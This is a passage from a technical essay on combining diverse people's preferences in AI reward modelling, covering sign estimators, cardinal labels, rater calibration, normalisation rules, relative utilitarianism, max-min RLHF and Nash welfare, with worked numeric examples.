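Under symmetry, the response with the higher average utility always wins most comparisons. Suppose x and y have the same average utility. We can match each person who prefers x by some amount with a person who prefers y by the same amount. Their chances of picking x add up to one, so x wins half the time. If we raise everyone's utility for x by the same amount, everyone becomes more likely to pick it, and x wins more than half the time.

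The paper assumes symmetry for each response separately, but the proof needs it for the differences between responses. Suppose three people value x at −1, 0 and 1, and y at 0, 1 and −1, respectively. Both sets of values are symmetric and average zero. But the differences, x minus y, are −1, −1 and 2, which are not symmetric, and x wins only 47% of the time.

The sign estimator uses this result by replacing the logistic loss with a count of the comparisons that the scores get wrong, so every error adds the same amount to the loss, whatever its size. With unlimited data and flexible enough scores, the best fit agrees with the majority on every pair. Under symmetry, majorities follow the averages, so they cannot form a cycle.

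The standard reward model lacks this guarantee. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that it can misorder two responses even when the majority favours the response with the higher average welfare in every pair, because it fits each response's overall win rate. They also found that it gets the order right when people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one, except for some unusual distributions. This condition requires all responses to be equally divisive, which seems unlikely when some take a side and others don't.

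Training to minimize a count of errors is harder, since a small change in the scores usually leaves the count the same. Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation that they sharpen during training. They also prove that, for rewards that are a weighted sum of features, the error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The method recovers the relative weights of the features but not the overall scale of the rewards.

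To test the method, the researchers simulated 200 people using "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response to the other. The researchers then fitted weights to each twin, treated the average of these weights as the truth, and generated labels from randomly chosen twins.

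The angle between the estimated and true weights fell from 63 degrees with the standard loss to 41 degrees with the sign estimator, where 0 is a perfect match. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked differently from the true average fell from 12% to 8%. A more complicated method that tracks who gave each label and sorts people into groups also beat the standard loss, but not the sign estimator.

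The researchers did not make the personas symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some asymmetry. But the personas mostly agreed. Two random personas differed by an average of only 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a response. The sign estimator's advantage did grow when the researchers exaggerated these differences. The true average also uses each persona's log odds unadjusted, so a persona counts for more if GPT-4o-mini gives it more extreme probabilities.

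The sign estimator fails when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. If 70% of people gain 1 from a new option and 30% lose 3, both the sign estimator and the standard method wrongly favor the new option, because it wins 52.6% of comparisons. The symmetry assumption rules out this kind of population, but developers can't tell from the win rate alone whether the assumption holds, because they would also see 52.6% if everyone gained 0.10 from the new option.

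### Comparing nearly identical responses

If responses can vary gradually, anonymous comparisons can sometimes be enough to estimate average welfare. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2012 result by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues. It implies that if utility is a weighted sum of features and the data include all kinds of very small differences between responses, choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model determine the average weights.

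When differences are small, the logistic curve is almost straight, so a win rate 1 percentage point above 50% corresponds to an average gain of about 0.04. Suppose we can turn y into x in ten steps, and each step changes everyone's utility by a tenth of their total gain or loss. At each step, the later version wins 50.4% of the comparisons in population 1 and 49.6% in population 2, so we can now tell the two populations apart. The estimated gains from the ten steps in population 1 add up to about 0.165, close to the true average of 0.168.

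This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which allow any utilities for a fixed list of responses. But it would be difficult in practice, because developers would need roughly 60,000 comparisons across the ten steps to distinguish 50.4% from 50% with reasonable confidence. They would also have to trust that the logistic formula holds for differences people barely notice. If annotators ignored such small changes and guessed, the result at every step would be 50%.

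### Several answers from the same person

Developers could also ask each person to compare x and y more than once. If they ask twice, the chance that a random person picks x both times is 33% in each of our two populations, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. Developers can therefore tell from two answers per person that people disagree, but not which side has more at stake. They could tell that from a third answer, since the chance of picking x three times is 26.1% in population 1 and 22.9% in population 2.

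These calculations treat a person's repeated answers about a pair as independent, but real annotators would probably remember what they said. Asking about different pairs makes more sense, but then we need a model of how a person's preferences on one pair relate to their preferences on another.

Shirali and colleagues use two labels from each annotator to estimate how much the annotators' utilities vary, and then correct DPO for this variation. In a small simulation with three types of people, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the ones with the highest average reward. The correction approximates the win rate as

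σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) × V

where d is the average gain and V is the variance of people's gains. But σ″(0) is zero, so an average gain of zero fits a 50% win rate whatever the variance. The correction therefore can't tell population 1 from population 2.

Two comparisons can reveal much more if we assume more about people's utilities. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, and that people always choose the response they prefer. It shows that two comparisons per person are then enough to recover the whole distribution of people's weights, and that one is enough if people also say how strong their preference is. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reached a similar result for Bradley-Terry choices. Both results need further conditions on the problem's structure.

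A second comparison from each person helps distinguish a population that is indifferent to summary length from one split evenly between people who want long summaries and people who want short ones. With one comparison per person, long summaries are chosen 50% of the time in both populations. If each person compares a long and a short summary for each of two articles, half of the indifferent people choose the same length twice, while nearly everyone in the split population does. Anyone who cares about inequality needs to know which population it is, because a long summary serves half of the split population badly.

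*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* also proves that one comparison per person is enough to choose the response with the highest average utility. This works because the paper's linear model rules out many of the populations that the impossibility theorems allow. But if people choose without noise, multiplying all of one person's weights by ten changes none of their choices. We can compute an average only after putting everyone's utilities in a common unit by deciding how large each person's weights are, for example by giving everyone's the same overall size.

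### Best-of-three questions, known types and response times

Asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal differences between populations that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses x, y, z from best to worst and the other half ranks them z, y, x. In a second population, half rank them y, x, z and the other half z, x, y. Every pair is tied in both populations. But when people choose from all three, nobody in the first population picks y and nobody in the second picks x.

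Halpern and colleagues report that Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2026. Under suitable structural conditions, in a model where choices depend on hidden utilities, answers to best-of-three questions can reveal almost everything about how those utilities are distributed. But without noise, complete answers about every set of three would give us only each person's ranking. To learn how much people gain or lose, we still have to assume something about noise or the distribution of utilities.

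Developers could instead find out which type of person each annotator is, for example with a questionnaire. Shirali and colleagues tested their method, which uses only unanimous answers, on a version of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. They simulated people who preferred long, medium-length or short text, and sampled answers for each pair of responses until all three types agreed. Agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for a policy trained directly on the comparisons.

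Repeating a question until everyone agrees is easy in a simulation, but it could be very expensive with real annotators. Developers would also need types whose members want nearly the same things, and demographic groups are probably too varied for that.

Response times could help even if each person answers anonymously and only once. Halpern and colleagues cite two 2026 papers by Echenique, Fallah and co-authors on inferring strength of preference from response times. In population 1, the person with the strong preference makes 60% of the choices for x but 7% of the choices for y. Suppose people take 1.4 seconds to express a strong preference and 2.2 seconds to express a mild one. Choices for x then take 1.7 seconds on average, and choices for y take 2.1. In population 2 the pattern is reversed, so the response times show which side has more at stake.

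But Person 1 might read faster than the others, or care less about getting the answer right. Long responses also take more time to read, whatever people think of them. Developers could measure each person's usual speed on other questions and adjust for it, but then they would need to record who gave each answer.

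## Ratings, stated intensity and money

Developers could also ask people directly how much better one response is than another, for example as a score out of 100 or an amount of money. These answers give more information than a choice does. But to add up different people's answers, we still need to know whether Ann's 80 means the same as Ben's 80.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Richer feedback can help even when only one person's preferences matter. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a model that differ on three prompts. Version A fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and version B has slightly better style on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the developer values the medical fix at 100 and each style improvement at 0.2, A is far better overall.

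Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use an example like this to explain a general result, which they prove with two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt and model 2 to the second. Two developers agree on this, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Both would label every pair of responses identically, so any training method that uses only these labels must choose the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. More labels wouldn't help, because each label compares two responses to the same prompt.

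Using choice noise as a unit doesn't solve this either. People would pick the better response almost every time whether the other one contained an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice.

Training makes trade-offs between prompts anyway. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with.

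We may know how the options rank for each prompt and each person, but we can't tell from these rankings how to weigh one prompt against another or one person against another. A developer can weigh prompts by saying which of two models they would rather have, but no annotator experiences both Ann's gain and Ben's loss.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

To measure the size of each improvement, Whitfill and Slocum hired five people to label over 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. For each pair, the labeler picked the better response and stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get it instead of the worse one. Some labels used a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit instead of a dollar. The labelers reported that labeling a pair this way took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

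In one example from the resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, a full answer about data structures was worth 6.34 more than a reply containing only a spreadsheet error message. In another, a formal definition of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13 more than a chatty one.

The reward model then learns to match the stated amounts, w, by minimising

loss = Σ (r(chosen) − r(rejected) − w)²

Whitfill and Slocum mostly tested a version of DPO that uses the same squared error. In one experiment, labelers compared two simple models that differed on only three prompts. The new method favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers piloted several set-ups and expanded the one with promising results.

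In a simulation where the labels gave the exact differences in reward, the new method raised average reward 50% more than DPO did. The gains were smaller for a chatbot trained on the human labels. On held-out pairs, the new method favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for DPO. Weighting the pairs by the stated amounts raises these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The new method did worse than DPO on differences of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, which is roughly what one would hope for from a method that prioritises important improvements. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, its win rate against GPT-4 was 5.9%, up from 3.8%.

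### One person's scale and another's

Whitfill and Slocum say they are fitting only the developer's preferences, not combining different people's. But the training data mix amounts from five labelers, who agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small shared set.

To make the amounts comparable, the researchers divide each labeler's numbers by the standard deviation of those numbers. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change which model is best. But the theorem applies only when the whole reward function is multiplied by the same constant. Dividing five people's numbers by five different constants changes how much each person counts, just as halving Ann's utilities did.

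Karni and Weymark distinguish three questions: whether strength of preference means anything, whether we can measure it for one person, and whether we can compare it between people. They answer yes to all three, but they defend the comparison between people as a value judgment. Even perfectly honest and precise ratings might settle only the first two questions, leaving each person's ratings on a separate scale.

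### Correcting for how people use a scale

People given the same scale use it differently. Some keep their scores close together, some spread them out, and some are generous to everything. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models these habits by fitting a line for each person:

rating = α × reward + β + noise

The reward comes from a model trained on everyone's preferences. The offset β is the rating a person gives to a response with zero reward, and the slope α is how many points they add for each extra unit of reward.

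Someone who has rated only a few responses gives us a poor estimate of their own line. PEBS therefore moves each person's slope towards the average slope:

α used = ω × own α + (1 − ω) × average α, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² measures how much the true slopes vary between people, and V is the uncertainty in this person's estimated slope. Suppose the average slope is 10 and the slope estimated from Ann's ratings is 20. If V equals τ², ω is 0.5 and PEBS uses 15. If V is three times τ², it uses 12.5. PEBS treats offsets the same way.

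Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants. The typical error in predicting a held-out rating fell from 25.5 points with one line for everyone to 23.3 points with adjusted individual lines, a drop of 8.6%. Individual lines without the adjustment had an error of 23.7 points. Demographic groups could not replace individual corrections, because only one of six traits, gender, had a clear link to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation. PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of people. It also pulls the lines of people with few ratings furthest towards the average, so Raj recommends checking how it affects minorities.

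Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, which was most of the improvement. Offsets matter when people rate different responses, because a generous rater then raises the average of only the responses they saw. If everyone rates every response, offsets don't affect which response has the highest average. The slopes determine how much each person counts, and correcting them added only about one percentage point to the gain.

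PEBS predicts the rating each person would give. To combine people's ratings, we would instead convert each rating back into a reward by subtracting the person's offset and dividing by their slope. This assumes that a unit of reward benefits everyone equally and that people differ only in how they turn the benefit into a score. If Ann's scores run from 10 to 90 and Ben's from 45 to 55, Ann may like extreme numbers, or Ben may care less.

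A low slope can also mean that someone disagrees with the majority. If a person often dislikes what others like, their ratings will barely rise with the shared reward. Dividing by this small slope would greatly magnify their ratings, even if they already use the whole scale.

Raj reports that differences in slope on PRISM come mostly from differences in people's values rather than noise in their ratings. If so, removing them would discard information we want. But a stable habit of giving extreme scores would also cause differences that aren't noise, so we can't tell from this result alone how much is habit. To measure that habit, developers could ask everyone to rate the same few reference responses, but this only helps if those responses matter equally to everyone.

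### Giving everyone the same range

Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as we did earlier, is one kind of normalisation, which means choosing each person's scale by a fixed rule. These are the totals for Ann, Ben and Cem under four options:

| Rule for each person's utilities | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 12 | 11 | 10 | x |
| Equal range: worst is 0, best is 1 | 1 | 1.625 | 2 | z |
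| Equal sum: they add up to 1 | 0.965 | 1.019 | 1.016 | y |
| Equal length: their squares add up to 1 | 1.435 | 1.578 | 1.615 | z |

Each response wins under at least one rule. Equal sum and equal length also depend on where each person's zero lies. If we first set everyone's worst response to 0, both rules pick z. Equal range gives the same result whatever zeros and units we start with.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) combined people's views on how to allocate donor hearts. Twenty-six people each made about 40 comparisons between possible outcomes for the whole allocation system, described by six objectives such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. The researchers inferred the relative weight each person gave to each objective, but they still had to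 choose a scale for each person.

They call equal sum and equal length equivalent. This is true for one person, because both rules give the same ranking, but they can produce different averages across people. A person who cares about a single objective gives it a weight of 1 under either rule. A person who cares equally about all six gives each a weight of 0.17 under equal sum and 0.41 under equal length, and so counts about 2.4 times as much under equal length.

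Suppose policy P scores 0.2 higher than policy Q on the first person's favourite objective and 0.2 lower on each of the other five. The first person gains 0.2 from P under either rule. The second person loses 0.13 from P under equal sum, so P has the higher combined score, but loses 0.33 under equal length, so Q does.

The paper's appendix averages weight vectors scaled to equal length and notes that all the weights must be normalised in the same way, while the main text reports weights that add up to 1. The choice of normalisation probably matters little for the study's main comparison, because almost any set of weights would favour the policy that the researchers optimised. In simulations, that policy did better than current US policy on every objective except the distance that hearts travel.

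Equal range violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Ben and Cem come to dislike x much more, and their utilities for it fall to −3. Their ranges widen, so the difference between y and z takes up a smaller share of each range. The totals are now 1 for x, 2.11 for y and 2 for z, so y overtakes z although nobody has changed their mind about either.

When there are only two responses, equal range is the same as majority voting, because everyone gives 1 to one response and 0 to the other. In the earlier example, where 70% of people gain 1 from a new option and 30% lose 3, equal range would pick the new option, even though it does more harm than good overall.

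Setting one range for each person across all prompts works better than setting a separate range for every prompt. If a person's stakes are 100 on a medical prompt and 0.2 on each of two others, separate ranges would make all three count equally. With one range for the whole policy, the medical prompt keeps 99.6% of that person's influence. To do this, developers need to know the trade-offs between prompts, which Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure.

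### The case for relative utilitarianism

Economists call scaling each person's utilities to the same range and adding them up relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) defend it in *Relative Utilitarianism* with weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They start by arguing for giving up independence. To learn from people's preferences whether Ann prefers x to y more strongly than Ben prefers y to x, we have to see how each of them compares x and y with other things, and independence rules that out.

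Dhillon and Mertens change Arrow's conditions mainly by letting the social ranking respond to changes in people's strength of preference, as measured by lotteries. They prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the revised conditions.

Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by determining the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves unspecified. They measure strength of preference by probability. If switching from one lottery to another is as good for Ann as a 10-percentage-point increase in her chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst, the strength of her preference is 0.1. Their impartiality condition requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent.

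Suppose Ann gains 0.1 and Ben loses 0.1. With weights a and b, the weighted sum changes by 0.1a − 0.1b. Society is indifferent only if this change is zero, so a must equal b. The same argument applies to any pair of people whose preferences differ enough for such cases to exist.

Equal weights follow from a clear principle, but the principle already treats everyone's best-to-worst range as equally important. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. Users for whom the choice of response hardly matters are a harder problem for a reward model, because they get the same range as users whom a bad response could seriously hurt.

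### Money as a unit

A dollar is worth more to some people than to others, so money doesn't provide a common unit for comparing their utilities. Suppose the utilities in the table for Ann, Ben and Cem are fully comparable, and a dollar is worth one unit to Ben and Cem but two to Ann, who is poorer. Ann gains 8 units from getting x instead of z, so she would pay up to $4 for the change. Ben and Cem lose 4 and 2 units, so together they would pay up to $6 to prevent it. Willingness to pay therefore ranks z above x, although x has the higher total utility.

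Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they spend, which is reasonable for small amounts. To compare people, we would also need a dollar to be worth the same to the rich and the poor. Dividing each labeler's answers by their standard deviation is another normalisation. It removes the effect of income on the size of the answers, but it also removes any difference in how much people care.

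Economists often measure how well off someone is by the amount of money that would leave them equally well off at a fixed set of prices, a measure called money-metric utility. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (Capéau, De Sadeleer and Maes, 2025) shows that the choice of prices can decide who counts as worse off. Suppose two people each have one cup of coffee and one cup of tea, but one only drinks coffee and the other only drinks tea. If coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1, the measure puts the coffee drinker at $2 and the tea drinker at $1. If we swap the prices, the tea drinker counts as better off. The paper leaves the choice of prices to researchers' ethical views.

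### When a common unit exists

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when it is coherent to treat people's utilities as sharing a unit. They look for a kind of change that can be made in any feasible amount t and that raises everyone's utility by t from any starting point. If such a change exists, it can serve as the common unit, and they show that the usual conditions then lead to adding up people's utilities.

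Such a change has to benefit everybody, so a common unit cannot exist if people's interests are too opposed. For example, if policies mix x, y and z with different probabilities, any shift in the probabilities that helps both Ben and Cem hurts Ann, so these three responses give us no common unit.

Now add a garbled response that is worth 0 to everyone. Moving probability from it to x helps all three people, and so does moving probability from it to z. Either can be the unit, and we convert people's utilities by dividing them by what each person gains from the change:

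| Unit | Divide Ann, Ben and Cem by | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From garbled to x | 9, 1, 2 | 3 | 5.94 | 7.11 |
| From garbled to z | 1, 5, 4 | 9.7 | 5.55 | 3 |

The first unit makes z the best response, and the second makes x the best. Both units are coherent, and Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between such units takes further economic or ethical arguments. If everyone agrees on which outcome is best and which is worst, we can use the shift from worst to best as each person's unit. Adding up utilities measured this way is called relative utilitarianism.

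Their theory can still rule out some methods. In one example, a government can raise the same revenue by taxing either of two goods. Three households spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income on the first good, and the third household has twice the income of each of the others. If the common unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, taxing the first good does less harm, with a total loss of 0.65 against 0.88 for the second. Adding money-metric utilities instead gives losses of 1.55 for the first good and 1.31 for the second, so taxing the second looks better. This sum gives a 1% rise in the third household's cost of living three times as much weight as the same rise for the first household. Caradonna and Raines prove that no common unit could justify these money-metric numbers.

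### The incentive to exaggerate

All these methods assume people answer honestly, but someone who knows that stronger answers count for more has a reason to exaggerate. If we add up ratings, Ann can gain influence by giving her favourite response the highest score and everything else the lowest.

Giving everyone's ratings the same range stops people from gaining influence by multiplying all their numbers, but they can still misreport their ratings of the options between their best and worst. With honest answers, z wins with 2 against 1.625 for y. If Ann claims to like y as much as x, the total for y rises to 2.25, and she gets y instead of z, her least favourite. If everyone exaggerates like this and gives only the highest and lowest scores, the ratings no longer show strength of preference.

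*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns of this problem in medicine. Transplant centres have an incentive to perform as many transplants as possible while keeping their results good enough for regulators, so their stated priorities may serve their own interests. The paper recommends using mechanism design, the study of rules that give people reason to answer honestly.

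The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a procedure uses neither chance nor payments and can lead to three or more outcomes, it either makes someone a dictator or sometimes rewards strategic answers. This applies to ratings as well as rankings.

Payments can remove the incentive to exaggerate. In a scheme that the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed in the 1970s, each person pays for the loss their answer causes to everyone else. Suppose the utilities in the table are in dollars. Without Ann, z would win with $9, and x would get only $3. Her answer makes x win, so she pays the $6 difference, which is less than the $8 she gains from having x instead of z. If x were worth only $6 to her, she would gain only $5 from having it instead of z, and exaggerating to get it would still cost her $6. But the scheme measures everything in dollars, so it also favours people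 with more money.

A fixed budget might be more practical. If annotators had 100 points to divide among many prompts, putting more on one prompt would leave fewer for the others, which would discourage exaggeration. People could still save their points for prompts where they expect a close result. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying such budgets, as well as choices between lotteries.

Paid annotators may have the opposite incentive. Whitfill and Slocum paid theirs about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with other annotators. The bonuses give annotators a reason to report what they expect others to say, which would hide the disagreements that an aggregation rule is supposed to settle.

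## Protecting the worst-off group: max-min and Nash welfare

Most of the methods so far maximize the average, which can leave some people badly served. To prevent this, developers could instead train the policy to help whichever group is worst off. But first they have to work out which group that is, and they can't tell from people's choices between responses.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the max-min rule to groups of annotators. They choose the number of groups in advance, start with one reward model per group, and repeat two steps until the groups settle:

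1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

The algorithm then trains the policy. Before each update, it computes each group's average reward under the current policy and picks the group with the lowest. The update moves the policy towards responses that this group prefers, with the usual KL penalty. If another group then has the lowest average, the next update uses that group's reward instead.

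In a small experiment with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating 60 users from two groups. After four rounds, the clustering step had assigned every user to the correct group. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller, which is worse than guessing.

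GPT-4 also judged the trained models against the original Tulu2-7B. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's, compared with 55% and 45% for the single reward model trained on the lopsided data. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from an even split of users, so a fairer baseline is a single reward model also trained on an even split, which won 56% and 52%. Across three pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF beat this baseline by 1 to 8 points per group. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so these gains are weak evidence.

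Later work found that the method works poorly when the worst-off group is small, because that group's reward model has little data to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment and found that the minority needed to make up about 20% of the data to come close to parity with the majority. Their method learns some features from everyone's choices and gives each group its own weights on those features.

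In a version of the task where both groups liked short reviews, this raised the minority's score from 0.59 to 0.69 when the minority was 1% of the data. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81. On maths problems, the new method did much better (0.29 against 0.14) when the minority was 5% of the data, but slightly worse at 15% and 20%. Sharing features may worsen a group's results once it has enough data of its own.

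### Between the average and the minimum

Developers don't have to choose between the average and the minimum. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a family of rules that score each response by

(1/α) × log(average of e^(α × reward))

where the average runs over people. As α approaches 0, the score approaches the ordinary average, and as α goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest reward. When α is −1, a small gain for one person counts e times as much, or about 2.7 times, as the same gain for someone who is one unit better off.

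For Ann, Ben and Cem, response x has the highest average, but y overtakes it once α falls below about −0.06. When α is −1, x scores 1.79, y scores 3.55 and z scores 2.03.

Adding 10 to everyone's rewards adds 10 to every score, so the ranking stays the same. Doubling everyone's rewards has the same effect on the ranking as doubling α, so the meaning of α depends on the unit. With power means, changing the common unit doesn't affect the ranking, but shifting the common zero can.

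MaxMin-RLHF compares groups by their average reward over all the policy's responses, so a group can make up for a loss on one prompt with a gain on another. Park and colleagues instead combine people's rewards for each response first, so gains elsewhere can't offset a response that someone hates.

### Comparisons do not show who is worst off

In the earlier example with Ann, Ben and Cem, adding 10 to Ann's utilities changes none of her choices, but it switches the max-min pick from y to z. Park and colleagues' rule with α at −1 also switches from y to z.

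We therefore can't learn people's levels from comparisons, which is why Shirali and colleagues' result rules out max-min and Nash welfare. The result also rules out every member of Park and colleagues' family except the average.

A trained reward model still outputs numbers, so every implementation has a zero point, even if nobody chose it. In a neural network, the zero point may depend on the initial settings and how the network was trained. In Mukherjee and colleagues' theory, rewards are weighted sums of features, so the zero point is the reward of an imaginary response whose features are all zero. There is no reason to think such a response would leave different groups equally well off.

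Mukherjee and colleagues also present a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose own ideal policy spreads its probability most evenly over the responses, as measured by entropy. This can't be true for every choice of zeros. Suppose the starting model gives x, y and z equally often and τ is 1. Cem's ideal policy is then the most evenly spread of the three. If we add 10 to Ann's and Cem's rewards, Ben is the worst off under every response, but all three ideal policies stay the same. The paper's estimate of how much data max-min training needs relies on this lemma.

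Another of Park and colleagues' methods sets a zero point implicitly. Labellers give each answer a probability instead of picking one, and the strictest version of the method scores each answer by the lowest probability anyone gave it. Since each labeller's probabilities must add up to one, nobody can raise all of theirs at once.

If Ann, Ben and Cem state their choice probabilities for the three responses, the lowest are 1.3% for x, 0.7% for y and 0.03% for z, so max-min picks x. The same preferences have now led to x, y and z, depending on where each person's zero is set. A shared lower bound on everyone's rewards does not guarantee that pooling probabilities matches combining rewards, although Park and colleagues state that it does. If we shift the utilities so that everyone's worst response is worth 0, max-min on the utilities picks y, while pooling the probabilities still picks x.

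### Choosing a zero

Suppose people ask a model about the dose of a medicine. Half are carers, who want details, and half are patients, who would rather have a cautious answer:

| | Refusal | Cautious answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Patients | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The numbers are in a common unit, and we measure them from a refusal only for convenience. The starting model gives the two answers equally often, which is worth 4 to carers and 2.5 to patients on average. Training can change how often it gives each one, and we ignore the KL penalty. The result of max-min depends on the zero:

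| Zero for each group | Carers at the start | Patients at the start | Worse-off group | Detailed answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 4 | 2.5 | patients | 29% |
| The starting model's average | 0 | 0 | neither | 50% |
| The group's best achievable result | −2 | −1.5 | carers | 57% |
| The cautious answer | 2 | −1.5 | patients | 0% |
| The detailed answer | −2 | 1.5 | carers | 100% |

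For the same policy and preferences, which group is worse off depends on the baseline we measure from. The patients are worse off if we measure from a refusal, so training makes the model more cautious. If we measure from each group's best result, training makes it less cautious because the carers are worse off.

If the baseline is a refusal, developers need to know how much each group gains from getting an answer at all. They can collect this data by letting annotators reject every response. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), the reward for a response is the log odds of choosing it over rejecting every response, so a positive reward means the response is acceptable. That rejection is close to a refusal if it means getting no answer.

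But the group that gains least from the model may not be the worst off. Someone in a crisis with nobody else to ask might gain a lot from any answer. If gains are measured relative to a refusal, that person would look like the best-off user, and max-min would give them no weight.

When a fixed reference response is scored as zero for every group, max-min selects a different policy only if it makes no group worse off, so each group has a veto. The same is true when the starting model's average is the zero, which is why the policy in the example stays at 50%. The veto protects people from losing out through training, but relying on it assumes that the starting model treats everyone fairly. If that model already serves one group much better than another, the veto protects that group's advantage.

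A reference can also be a standard of quality. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) suggests using a response at the 85th percentile of the starting model's outputs. The method transforms rewards so that improvements count almost fully below the reference and very little above it. If developers transformed each group's rewards this way and added up the results, large gains for a group that already had good answers could not make up for large losses to a group that didn't.

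If the zero is set at each group's best achievable result, a group's distance from it is what Chakraborty and colleagues call the alignment gap, the difference between the group's score under its own ideal policy and under the actual one. They use the gap to show what is wrong with a single reward, but their training algorithm does not set the zero this way. Minimising the largest gap treats every group as equally entitled to its ideal. A group that is hard to please might then get more than its share, because it falls far short of its ideal under almost any compromise.

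Developers could also ask annotators whether a response meets a fixed standard. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses labels that record whether a response's quality exceeds each of two thresholds, which lets the model recover both the average reward and how much it varies. Two thresholds could also put people on a common scale, since one would set the zero point and the distance between them would set the unit. This would work only if everyone meant the same thing by, say, "acceptable" and "excellent".

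### Nash welfare

Nash welfare multiplies people's gains, each measured from a zero point. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but Nash welfare is higher for the first because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

Like max-min, the rule depends on where we set the zero of each person's utility scale. If we subtract 2 from the utilities of the half who prefer the second response, the products become 0 × 2 and 1 × 1, and the second response wins.

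Unlike max-min, though, Nash welfare doesn't need a common unit. Only percentage changes matter, so doubling one person's gain makes up for halving another's.

In the medicine example, if we measure rewards relative to a refusal, maximising the average means always giving the detailed answer. Maximising Nash welfare means giving it 42% of the time, and max-min means giving it 29% of the time. If the carers chose twice as precisely, their fitted rewards would double. The Nash welfare result would still be 42%, but the max-min result would fall to 0%. So Nash welfare doesn't give careful annotators extra weight, as long as we can measure everyone's gains from a meaningful zero.

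The economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura gave an axiomatic argument for Nash welfare in 1979. They measure each person's gain from an outcome that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, so nobody's gain is negative. This matters because Nash welfare multiplies the gains, and two losses multiplied together would look like a benefit. Such an outcome is harder to find for a language model. Measuring from a refusal can produce negative gains, because some people would rather have a refusal than a harmful answer.

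In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) keep rewards positive by adding the same large constant to everyone's. They note that the constant doesn't affect people's choices but may change which policy is best. For Ann, Ben and Cem, the products are 18, 48 and 20, so y wins, but x wins if we add more than about 13.3 to all nine utilities. As the constant grows, equal gains become similar percentage increases for everyone, so Nash welfare ranks options more like the average does. Developers who pick a very large constant to make sure rewards stay positive therefore lose most of the protection for the badly off.

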